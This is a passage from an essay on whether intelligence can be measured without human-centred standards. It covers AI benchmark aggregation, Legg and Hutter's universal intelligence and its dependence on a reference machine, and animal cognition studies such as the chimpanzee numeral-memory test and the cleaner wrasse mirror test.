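Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't cleanly capture capability, and chose one for simplicity. Claude models did better than their method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI likewise warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its own field. To show some of these differences, Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a general score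 of 155 might perform on mathematics as we would expect from a model scoring 160.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These aims are sensible, but economic value favours some tasks over others, as it does in OpenAI's definition of AGI. Someone who cared mainly about conversation or drawing would choose different tests. When Epoch AI launched the index in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it planned to let users select their own benchmarks "in case you disagree with our choices".

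Small gaps on the index may not reflect a real difference, even if we accept its choices. An Epoch AI table lists GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, released that June, at 162.5. Their intervals are about 159 to 165 and 159 to 166, so we can't tell from the index which is more capable. Both score about 35 points above the original GPT-4 and would probably still lead it under almost any reasonable choice of tests.

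### Tasks as voters

Another approach ranks models without adding up their scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks average numerical scores, while others use only the order of the models on each task and rank a model by how often it beats the rest. The second method makes differences in difficulty between tests irrelevant, but it creates a different problem.

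Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R. A fourth model, S, then joins.

| Number of tasks | Best to worst | After S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S is added, P and Q have each won 10 of their head-to-head comparisons and R has won 7. Afterwards Q leads P by 19 wins to 16, although P, Q and R rank in the same order as before on every task. Q moves ahead only because it beats S on all nine tasks, while P beats S on six.

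The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of problem is unavoidable in general when combining rankings. Suppose a rule must produce one consistent ranking of three or more models from any possible set of rankings on three or more tasks. Suppose also that it puts X above Y whenever every task does, and that its order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two. Arrow's theorem implies that a single task must then determine the overall ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to averages of numerical scores, because they use more information than rankings, but those averages still depend on how the tasks are weighted.

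Zhang and Hardt measured how serious these problems are in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use rankings. They compared each benchmark's *diversity*, meaning how much the order of the models varies from task to task, with its sensitivity to changes that shouldn't matter. For averages, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without altering their expected order, much like the unanswerable coding questions. For rankings, they added weaker models.

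More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77 for benchmarks that average scores, depending on how Zhang and Hardt measured changes in rank, and 0.61 or 0.50 for those that combine rankings. Some relationship was inevitable, because no change of weights can reverse two models if all the tasks agree on their order, so the size of the effect is more informative than its existence. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, in some cases leaving only about 1% of a task's answers intact, so their main results show how far a ranking could move in the worst case. But even when every task kept at least half its answers, some model on OpenLLM, a diverse leaderboard, could move about 45 places out of 100.

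This limits how much correlation between tasks can reassure us. A benchmark whose tasks all rank systems the same way gives a stable overall ranking, but most of those tasks add little information about the order. Tasks that measure something different add information but make the ranking depend more on how we combine the scores.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) asks when voting does work. It treats measures of performance, including accuracy, speed and length of output, as voters within each of the 57 subjects of a large knowledge test. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 by two measures to one, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 by two to one, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by two to one. The same kind of circle can arise among chess players. A search through sets of three measures found at least one such circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model to a ranking reversed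 the order of two others.

They also proved that majority voting gives a consistent ranking when the measures disagree in a sufficiently orderly way. This happens, for example, when we can line up the models so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, 1,426 (about 41%) met this condition in every subject. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible pattern of disagreement, so it is no reason to give up on combining results.

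But the result of a consistent vote still depends on which measures are included. In the formal logic example, someone chose to count shorter outputs as better. If we drop that measure, Qwen1.5 dominates GPT-3.5, because it is both faster and more accurate. GPT-4 is the most accurate of the three and also the slowest. It answers 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for Qwen1.5, but takes 0.17 seconds longer. We can't rank the two until someone decides how much extra accuracy would justify the delay.

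## Can intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

A hospital and a trading firm would probably weigh that delay differently, so each would get a ranking suited to its own work. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a measure that left no such decision to the user. Their measure covers every task a computer could set, and they derive each task's weight mathematically. They wanted it to apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots.

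Legg and Hutter still started with experts' definitions of human intelligence. They looked for what these had in common and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

### The measure, piece by piece

The *agent*, *π*, is anything that chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. A program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard can be an agent, because the definition does not depend on what goes on inside it.

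The *environment*, *μ*, is whatever responds to the agent. After each action it returns an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, "one head" wins half the time and each of the other guesses wins a quarter of the time. If each coin landed heads 90% of the time, "two heads" would win 81% of the time, and an agent that kept track of the results would switch to that guess.

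Legg and Hutter use rewards to set an agent's goal because some agents, such as dogs, can't understand an explanation of one. A trainer gives a dog food when it does the right thing, and Legg and Hutter apply the same method to every agent. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can. The environment's rule for giving rewards determines whether that means winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

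The *value*, *V*, is the total reward an agent is expected to collect in an environment. Which of two agents collects more can depend on how long they run. Suppose one quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while the other explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds, they have about 900 and 936. Researchers often give later rewards less weight, but then they have to decide how much less. To avoid that decision, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment sets its own balance between early and late rewards.

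The next piece is complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print it. A long string of random coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. The *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*, of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen *reference machine*. This machine has to be a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. An environment also has a Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can describe how it responds.

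Legg and Hutter give each environment a weight of 2^(−*K*), so every extra bit halves the weight. Adding up over all computable environments gives the agent's *universal intelligence*:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

If there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. An agent that earns 0.1 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0125, nearly 13 times as much.

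Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess has little weight in their measure, and outside chess Deep Blue misses patterns that the simpler program would learn.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly.

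Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank on their measure of intelligence. They think people would do well in very simple environments but might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses. This should make the measure seem unusual to a sceptic who suspects that people set standards they are sure to come out best on.

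### Why some environments have to count more

Counting every environment equally can give all agents the same score. Suppose an agent sees two binary digits and has to guess the third, and all eight possible sequences count equally. An agent that always guesses that the last digit will repeat is right in four of the eight, and so is one that always guesses it will change. Any other rule also gets four right, because each pair of digits is followed by a 0 in one sequence and a 1 in another.

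If 000 and 111 instead get a weight of 1/4 each and the other six sequences get 1/12 each, the agent that expects repetition scores 2/3 and its rival scores 1/3, a difference due entirely to the weights.

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, extend this point to methods of searching for good solutions. Any two methods perform equally well on average if all possible problems are weighted equally. Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply because their measure does not weight environments equally. It could not do so, because there are infinitely many computable environments and any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. They allow that someone might prove a more general theorem limiting how well computable agents can do, but they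 knew of none.

This reply saves the measure but makes it depend on the reason for preferring simple environments. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one. An agent that answers 58 has made no arithmetic error, but we would think it unintelligent.

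Legg and Hutter value correct use of Occam's razor above success. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible person is answering "Yes", but this time the stranger will shoot anyone who gives that answer. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the more intelligent answer, because an intelligent agent does what it has reason to expect will work. Weighting by simplicity rewards such agents on average.

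*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis of the definition. The objection is reasonable, because the measure would be very different without the razor. Legg and Hutter defend the razor partly by appealing to human judgement, noting that people generally consider it rational and that intelligence tests count 10 as the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8.

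### How much of the human is left

Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence "is in no way anthropocentric". This is correct about the content of the formula, which does not mention people, human senses, language or culture. A scientist from another planet could apply it without having heard of humans. The Turing test, by contrast, requires a machine to convince human judges that it is human. Legg and Hutter object that a machine may have to fake typing errors and hide its skill at arithmetic to pass, and that some judges have mistaken a person for a machine.

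People still designed the measure, and some of their choices are open to dispute. One is to ignore how much computation the agent uses, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out. An agent that needs a billion years to choose each move scores as well as one that makes the same moves at once, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. Several of the experts Legg and Hutter quote include limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines it as making the best use of them.

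Legg and Hutter argue for leaving resources out of the formula. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. Someone who thinks intelligence means achieving a lot with few resources will reject this, and the formula can't settle the disagreement because it already leaves resources out.

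They admit a more serious gap themselves. The choice of reference machine affects complexity, which determines the weights, so "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine". They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple, but do not prove it.

### What a change of machine costs

A program's length depends on its programming language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python to explain why this often matters little. A LISP interpreter written in Python has some fixed length. If a LISP program describes an object, the same program plus the interpreter describes it in Python. The same works in reverse, so the object's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant, however large the object is. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem.

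However, the constant can be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal computer and a string of a million random bits. A random program on that computer produces the string with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines another computer that prints the string whenever its input is a single 0. If the input starts with a 1, it removes the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. This computer is also universal, because it can run every program the ordinary one can. Yet a random program on it produces the string more than half the time.

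*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a limit for effects of this kind. If the complexities that two machines assign never differ by more than *c* bits, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^*c*. If *c* is 100 bits, about the information in a dozen typed characters, that factor is roughly 10^60.

Prediction can still work with a badly chosen machine. *Solomonoff induction*, named after Ray Solomonoff, predicts the next bit of a sequence by weighting every program that fits the bits so far. If the sequence is computable, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to that complexity, so it adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence is.

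Every new bit tests every hypothesis, whatever the predictor guessed. Suppose a false hypothesis starts with 1,000 times the weight of the true one. If the true hypothesis assigns probability 1 to each bit that occurs and the false one assigns it probability 1/2, each bit doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis. Ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024, which is enough to put the true hypothesis ahead.

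### An agent that never finds out

An agent that acts gets less help from experience, because it sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference to show that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI. Hutter invented AIXI and helped to define universal intelligence, and the paper's results count against both.

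Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. The construction works with any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that a program could follow, such as "always pull the left lever".

1. Start with the usual mixture of all computable environments, each weighted by simplicity.
2. Define a new environment that behaves exactly as this mixture predicts for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. As soon as the agent does anything else, this environment pays nothing, for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
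3. Give the new environment a weight of ½ and the usual mixture a weight of *ε*/2, where *ε* is a small number.
4. Run AIXI with these weights.

The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. Some universal computer therefore assigns roughly these weights from the start.

Suppose that, going by the usual mixture, the left lever pays 0.1 on average and the right lever 0.9, and set *ε* at 0.05. The new environment's share of the total weight is then 1/1.05, or about 95%, and the usual mixture's share is about 5%. While the agent pulls the left lever, both predict the same results, so it expects 0.1. If it pulls the right lever, it expects nothing with 95% of the weight and 0.9 with the rest:

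0.952 × 0 + 0.048 × 0.9 ≈ 0.043

It therefore pulls the left lever. Its observations then fit both hypotheses equally well, so their weights don't change, and it makes the same choice next time. If there is no hell, the agent gives up most of the reward it could have had, and nothing it observes can reveal the mistake. It would try the right lever only if the left one began to look almost worthless, since it would then have little to lose.

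Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, so does the dogmatic AIXI, which is worse than tossing a coin. An AIXI that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, because hell affects only later rewards.

An agent can avoid the trap by exploring even when it calculates that it shouldn't. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it starts from. Leike and Hutter doubt that this property is a good standard, although it looks like the objective one that universal intelligence was meant to provide. An agent can meet it by getting permanently stuck where rewards are very low, because the best possible performance there is easy to match. The agent also has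 to try actions that it has already calculated to be very harmful or dangerous.

### Almost any agent can come near the top

Leike and Hutter went on to show that, whichever reference machine we use to score universal intelligence, some version of AIXI built on a different machine will score almost as low as any agent can. We can also keep AIXI as it is and change the scoring, by giving nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

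At the other extreme, every computable policy, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score if the machine is chosen to suit it. The top score is the best that any policy achieves on that machine and may be low, because a dogmatic prior can make every alternative score worse than a poor policy.

We could avoid weights by saying that one agent is more intelligent than another only if it dominates the other. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens when we include all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment leads to the first point where their actions differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the first one does and nothing to one that acts as the second does. Another environment does the reverse. Each agent therefore beats the other somewhere, which makes every policy what economists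 call *Pareto optimal*. Dominance could at least put one bad system last when the tasks were coding and translation, but over all computable tasks it can't rank even the best learning program above a stone.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) suggests dealing with machine-dependence in a theory of physics by counting as predictions only what holds for every universal machine. Applied to intelligence, the same policy would leave almost nothing, because for any two agents that act differently, we can choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment that favours either one. No ranking of the two agents therefore holds on every machine.

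Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective", and it is in the sense that the score depends on a free choice of reference machine. But that machine is part of the criterion. Once it is chosen, each agent's score is a definite number that doesn't depend on who is judging, even if nobody can compute it. The measure is therefore criterion-relative, and the dogmatic machines are no more human than the ordinary ones. Legg and Hutter's definition gives no reason to use one machine rather than another, so its ranking is no more definitive than that of a leaderboard that gives coding half the weight.

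### Looking for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose a machine designed to favour a particular policy. Müller tried to express this mathematically, using the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. The computer with the million-bit string built in can imitate the ordinary one if we add a single 1 to the input, but the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate it. If we moved at random between the two, with each step leading to a computer that the current one imitates, we would spend almost all our time at the ordinary one. If the same held for all universal computers together, the share of time spent at each would measure how natural it was without anyone having to choose.

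These shares don't exist. Müller proved this by constructing an endless series of computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. He compares them to a computer virus. A random walk that enters the series may never come back, so it doesn't settle into fixed shares.

He also argues against every other attempt. Any computer's outputs can be renamed, so that it prints one string wherever it used to print another. A string that was simple may then be complex, and vice versa. He thinks any method that treats all computers alike must treat the renamed computer like the original, so some ambiguity will always remain. He has not proved this for all possible methods, and his own approach does work for some restricted sets of computers, although someone has to choose the set.

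We might instead require a machine to be easy to translate to and from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement might not exclude the dogmatic machines. With *ε* at 0.05, the dogmatic machine needs at most 5 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs grows with the complexity of the chosen policy, but "always pull the left lever" is a simple policy. The requirement therefore rules out Müller's million random bits much more convincingly than it rules out a simple dogma.

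Recent work has mostly accepted the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assumes a fixed canonical machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that a class of machines with real advantages for prediction can't allow arbitrary weights. *From Grind to Grasp* describes an earlier proposal by Peter Sunehag and Hutter to build better machines by making the most useful programs short. This seems sensible for an engineer, but judging which programs are useful brings back the preferences that universal intelligence was supposed to do without.

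*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a reference machine that is a "Schelling point", an option people settle on because it stands out. Everyone would then calculate the same scores, just as everyone who measures in metres gets the same lengths. Unlike a change from metres to feet, though, a change of reference machine can reverse the order of two agents. Agreement would make the ranking stable, but it would not give anyone who rejected the machine a reason to accept it.

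### The universe as the machine

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes the physical universe as a reference machine that nobody chose. He defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it, rather than the number of bits in a program. A computer with a million useless bits built in would have to store them somewhere, so it would be bulkier than one without them. He uses this to answer critics who construct bizarre reference machines on paper.

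This also counts somewhat against the dogmatic prior. A device that behaves like an ordinary environment but also monitors the agent and can cut off its rewards would presumably need more parts than the ordinary environment, so it should get less weight. Özkural doesn't prove this, and he is concerned with prediction rather than agents' scores.

His proposal also leaves several choices open. He offers six alternatives to volume, based on energy and on *action* (energy multiplied by time), and some of them include the energy or action needed to build the device. A large device that uses little energy could be more complex than a small device that uses a lot when measured by volume, but simpler when measured by energy. His formula also contains a number, *λ*, that sets how quickly weight falls as volume grows. If one device is 10 units larger than another, it gets 0.005% of the other's weight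 when *λ* is 1 and 90% when *λ* is 0.01. Özkural calls 1 the unbiased choice but allows that there may be physical reasons for a smaller value.

According to Özkural, Solomonoff had already found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior knowledge. Özkural agrees that solving any hard problem requires such knowledge, and lets a predictor store it in a separate memory. This is an improvement because it separates the measure of complexity from what a particular predictor knows, but it also means that the objective part contributes little to the predictions.

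### Software and what runs it

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the search for a natural machine starts from a mistake. Software does nothing until hardware or an interpreter runs it, so a claim about the intelligence of a program by itself has no definite meaning. He compares the idea of a software mind in a hardware body to Descartes's belief in a mind separate from the body, and calls it *computational dualism*. On this view, we should expect Leike and Hutter's theorems, because AIXI's success depends on both the program and its interpreter, and they changed the interpreter.

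Bennett describes the agent as part of its environment instead. He begins with the possible states of the world and treats a fact as the set of states in which it is true. A system can register only some facts, which he calls its *vocabulary*. A task consists of situations and the correct responses to them. Learning means finding, from a few examples, a rule that also gives correct responses in the larger task the examples came from.

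Several rules usually fit the examples. AIXI would favour the shortest, but Bennett favours the *weakest*, the one that rules out the least. Suppose a pupil has seen only that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. "The two numbers are equal and the answer is twice either" and "the answer is the sum of the two numbers" both fit. The second rule is weaker because it also allows 1 + 2 = 3, and it is the one that works for addition in general. A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, but two wordings of the same rule are equally weak because weakness depends on what the rule allows. Bennett proves that, within a given vocabulary, choosing the weakest correct rule gives the best chance of being right about a larger task, and this is his objective upper limit on intelligence.

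The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett argues that anything else would mean that the environment favoured some goals over others. But equal weighting also favours some things over others, depending on how we divide the world into tasks. Suppose one vocabulary has a single word for rain and another distinguishes drizzle from downpour. The second allows more tasks about rain, so rain counts for more when all tasks count equally. Bennett responds by comparing vocabularies, with the limit set by one that includes every fact. He accepts that no real system can have such a vocabulary.

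He has a good case that we should measure whole systems rather than programs in isolation. This removes one arbitrary element from the comparison, since a robot's behaviour doesn't depend on how we describe its code. But who comes first still depends on the decisions to identify intelligence with learning from few examples and to count tasks equally.

### General or universal?

The same question reached a wider public in late 2025, in an argument between Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because we can't hold enough possible continuations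 in memory.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepted that in practice, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is likely to meet. But he held that human brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, meaning that a system of their design could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering than that they play it imperfectly.

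LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about the facts than their exchange suggests. LeCun is talking about how well people perform with the brains they have, and Hassabis about what a brain could learn without limits. People's weakness at chess doesn't refute Hassabis, since he never claimed that people are the best at everything. But his version of generality can't be used to rank anyone. A very slow program that tries every possible solution in turn might also learn anything computable eventually, but nobody would call it as intelligent as a physicist.

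In a later paper, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition limited to human abilities cannot be general. That is a fair criticism of the name "artificial general intelligence". The researcher François Chollet draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar premises and tests machines on problems that humans can solve.

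### Putting people and programs through the same test

Legg and Hutter knew that their definition was not a test, and suggested building one by generating random programs, using each as an environment, and weighting an agent's results by the program's length. Because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, a tester would need a substitute, such as a measure based on a program's running time as well as its length.

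The C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, already used similar principles. It asks for the missing letter in sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the sequence alternates between one series that goes backwards through the alphabet and another that skips forwards. In each question, one answer is much simpler to explain than the others. This makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine, since a small change in complexity won't alter which answer is simplest. Legg and Hutter report that people's results were intuitively reasonable, but their main criticism is that the test-taker only has to observe and predict, not act.

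In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness built a prototype of the test that Legg and Hutter had sketched. They ran several artificial agents in environments generated by random programs and estimated a score for each agent. In the same year Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and others tried a related test on people, using an interface that let them choose actions and see rewards. People got scores similar to those of Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward each action brings.

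One response is to accept the result, since a measure free of human bias should be able to produce unwelcome results, and Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning programs. But few people would believe that Q-learning is about as intelligent as a person, and Insa-Cabrera and his colleagues took the scores as a reason to question the test, including whether its distribution of environments was right. Randomly generated environments rarely contain anything like the objects, language or other agents that people are good at dealing with.

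The researchers had good reasons to doubt a short, early test. But their doubt began with a prior belief about who is more intelligent, and that belief didn't come from the formula. If researchers keep adjusting the environments until people beat Q-learning comfortably, human judgement will have helped set the weights.

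## What have tests of animals shown about human-centred standards?

Psychologists who test animals have long had to decide whether a surprising result reflects something about the animal or a fault in the test. They have blamed the test both when an animal beat people and when it did worse than expected, and later experiments have sometimes shown whether they were right.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

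In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) reported that a young chimpanzee beat university students at a memory test. They worked in Japan with three chimpanzee mothers and their young. One of the mothers, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to learn to label sets of objects with Arabic numerals. When the young were four, the researchers began teaching them and their mothers to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen.

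In the main test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in scattered places on a screen. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares replaced them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. Guessing would succeed about once in 120 trials. The shortest exposure is too brief for the eyes to explore the screen.

Ai's son Ayumu got nearly 80% of trials right at every exposure. The nine students did about as well at the longest exposure but got only 40% right at the shortest, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. Ai scored below the students' average. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults, but Ayumu was the only young chimpanzee in this comparison, and they had chosen him as the best of the three.

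They also described the conditions as "exactly identical", but the preparation was very different. Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one. According to the cognitive science blog Cogsci.nl, the study's supplementary data show that the chimpanzee practised four times a day, five or six days a week.

Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two people much more practice, with 15,000 trials over about 15 weeks. Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh (2013), in *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia*, report that these two scored 93% and 97% at 210 milliseconds, against Ayumu's 79%. They had practised with exposures of 650 milliseconds, and their skill carried over to 210 milliseconds with hardly any experience of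 the shorter time. So although Ayumu's accuracy did not fall at short exposures even in his first session, this need not mean he had a natural gift for them.

Cook and Wilson's letter to *Science*, *In Practice, Chimp Memory Study Flawed* (2010), called the difference in practice between Ayumu and the students a "basic methodological error". Matsuzawa was unimpressed, and New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Ultimate Animal Experience?* (2014) quotes him as saying that he didn't understand "this need for us to always be superior in all domains". He may be right about some people's motives, but that doesn't answer the objection about practice. A better reply would be that nobody can match the preparation exactly, because the students had been putting numerals in order since childhood, while Ayumu had learned them as unfamiliar shapes.

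Chimpanzees may still do better than people on longer lists. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, turned the task into an online game and recorded about 16,500 trials from some 170 players. They found 66 players whose average on five numerals at the shortest exposure was within 5% of Ayumu's. However, they had selected these players for doing well on five numerals, and their game was easier because it never skipped a number. With nine numerals, the best player got only 18% of trials right. Roberts and Quillinan cite reports of chimpanzees reaching 80% with eight and conclude that chimpanzees remain better. But no player completed more than 3,382 trials, so we don't know how well a person would do after 15,000 trials with eight numerals.

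### Marks and mirrors

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test with chimpanzees. In this test, a researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal then tries to touch or remove the mark, it seems to recognise the reflection as its own. According to *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and house crows can also recognise themselves in mirrors.

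To pass the mirror test, an animal must recognise itself, see well enough to notice the mark, care about it and be able to reach it. An animal that recognised itself but didn't mind a spot on its face would fail.

*If a fish can pass the mark test* argues that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, suits the mark test unusually well. It eats parasites that it spots on the skin of larger fish, so it has the eyesight and the motive to respond to a coloured mark. It has no hands, but it can scrape its throat against the bottom of a tank. It usually responds to a parasite by biting it, so a wrasse that mistook its reflection for another fish should bite the mirror.

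In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, all ten fish passed the mirror test. They scraped their throats about three times an hour when they had both a mark and a mirror, and never before the researchers added the mark or uncovered the mirror. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, got the same result from all 14 fish with brown marks. Blue and green marks, which don't look like parasites, did not make the fish scrape, so researchers who had used only those colours would have recorded that the species failed.

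The comparison with no mirror matters because an animal may feel a mark without seeing it. Zimmer (2010) published this objection to a study of monkeys with head implants. The monkeys might have explored the implants because they felt them, and the study hadn't shown that they did so more often with a mirror.

Sceptics have other objections to the wrasse results. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a commentary on the early results, notes that the fish swam upside down and repeated odd movements in front of the mirror up to 400 times a day, but argues that this need not mean they were checking whether the reflection moved with them. The commentary also considers it generous to count behaviour without self-touching as inspecting one's own body. An animal might also pass the mirror test merely by matching the movements it feels itself making with those it sees.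 *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* attributes this objection to Alain Morin and points out that the classic studies hadn't ruled it out for chimpanzees either. Anyone who uses it against the wrasse should therefore doubt the chimpanzee's result too.

Photographs help to answer Morin because they don't move. Wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they were much less aggressive towards their own picture. Unmarked fish also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a mark added. Familiarity with their own face might explain the drop in aggression, but it doesn't explain the scraping on its own.

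*Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* proposes timing as a further check, on the grounds that a fish that was already self-aware could recognise itself quickly, while one that had to learn an association could not. This argument is weaker than the evidence from the photographs, since some animals learn associations after a single experience.

It is now much clearer that the cleaner wrasse can pass the mark test than what passing shows. Passing is at most a sign of self-awareness, and such signs can mislead. In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that fish that recognise themselves also form a mental image of their bodies. Someone could accept that the wrasse recognises its reflection and still doubt that it has much of an inner life.

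### The elephant and the cube

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees suddenly solve problems, using sticks and boxes to reach bananas. Elephants did badly at similar tasks, which was surprising given their large brains and reputation for intelligence. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues suspected that the elephants did badly because of the tasks, not because they lacked insight.

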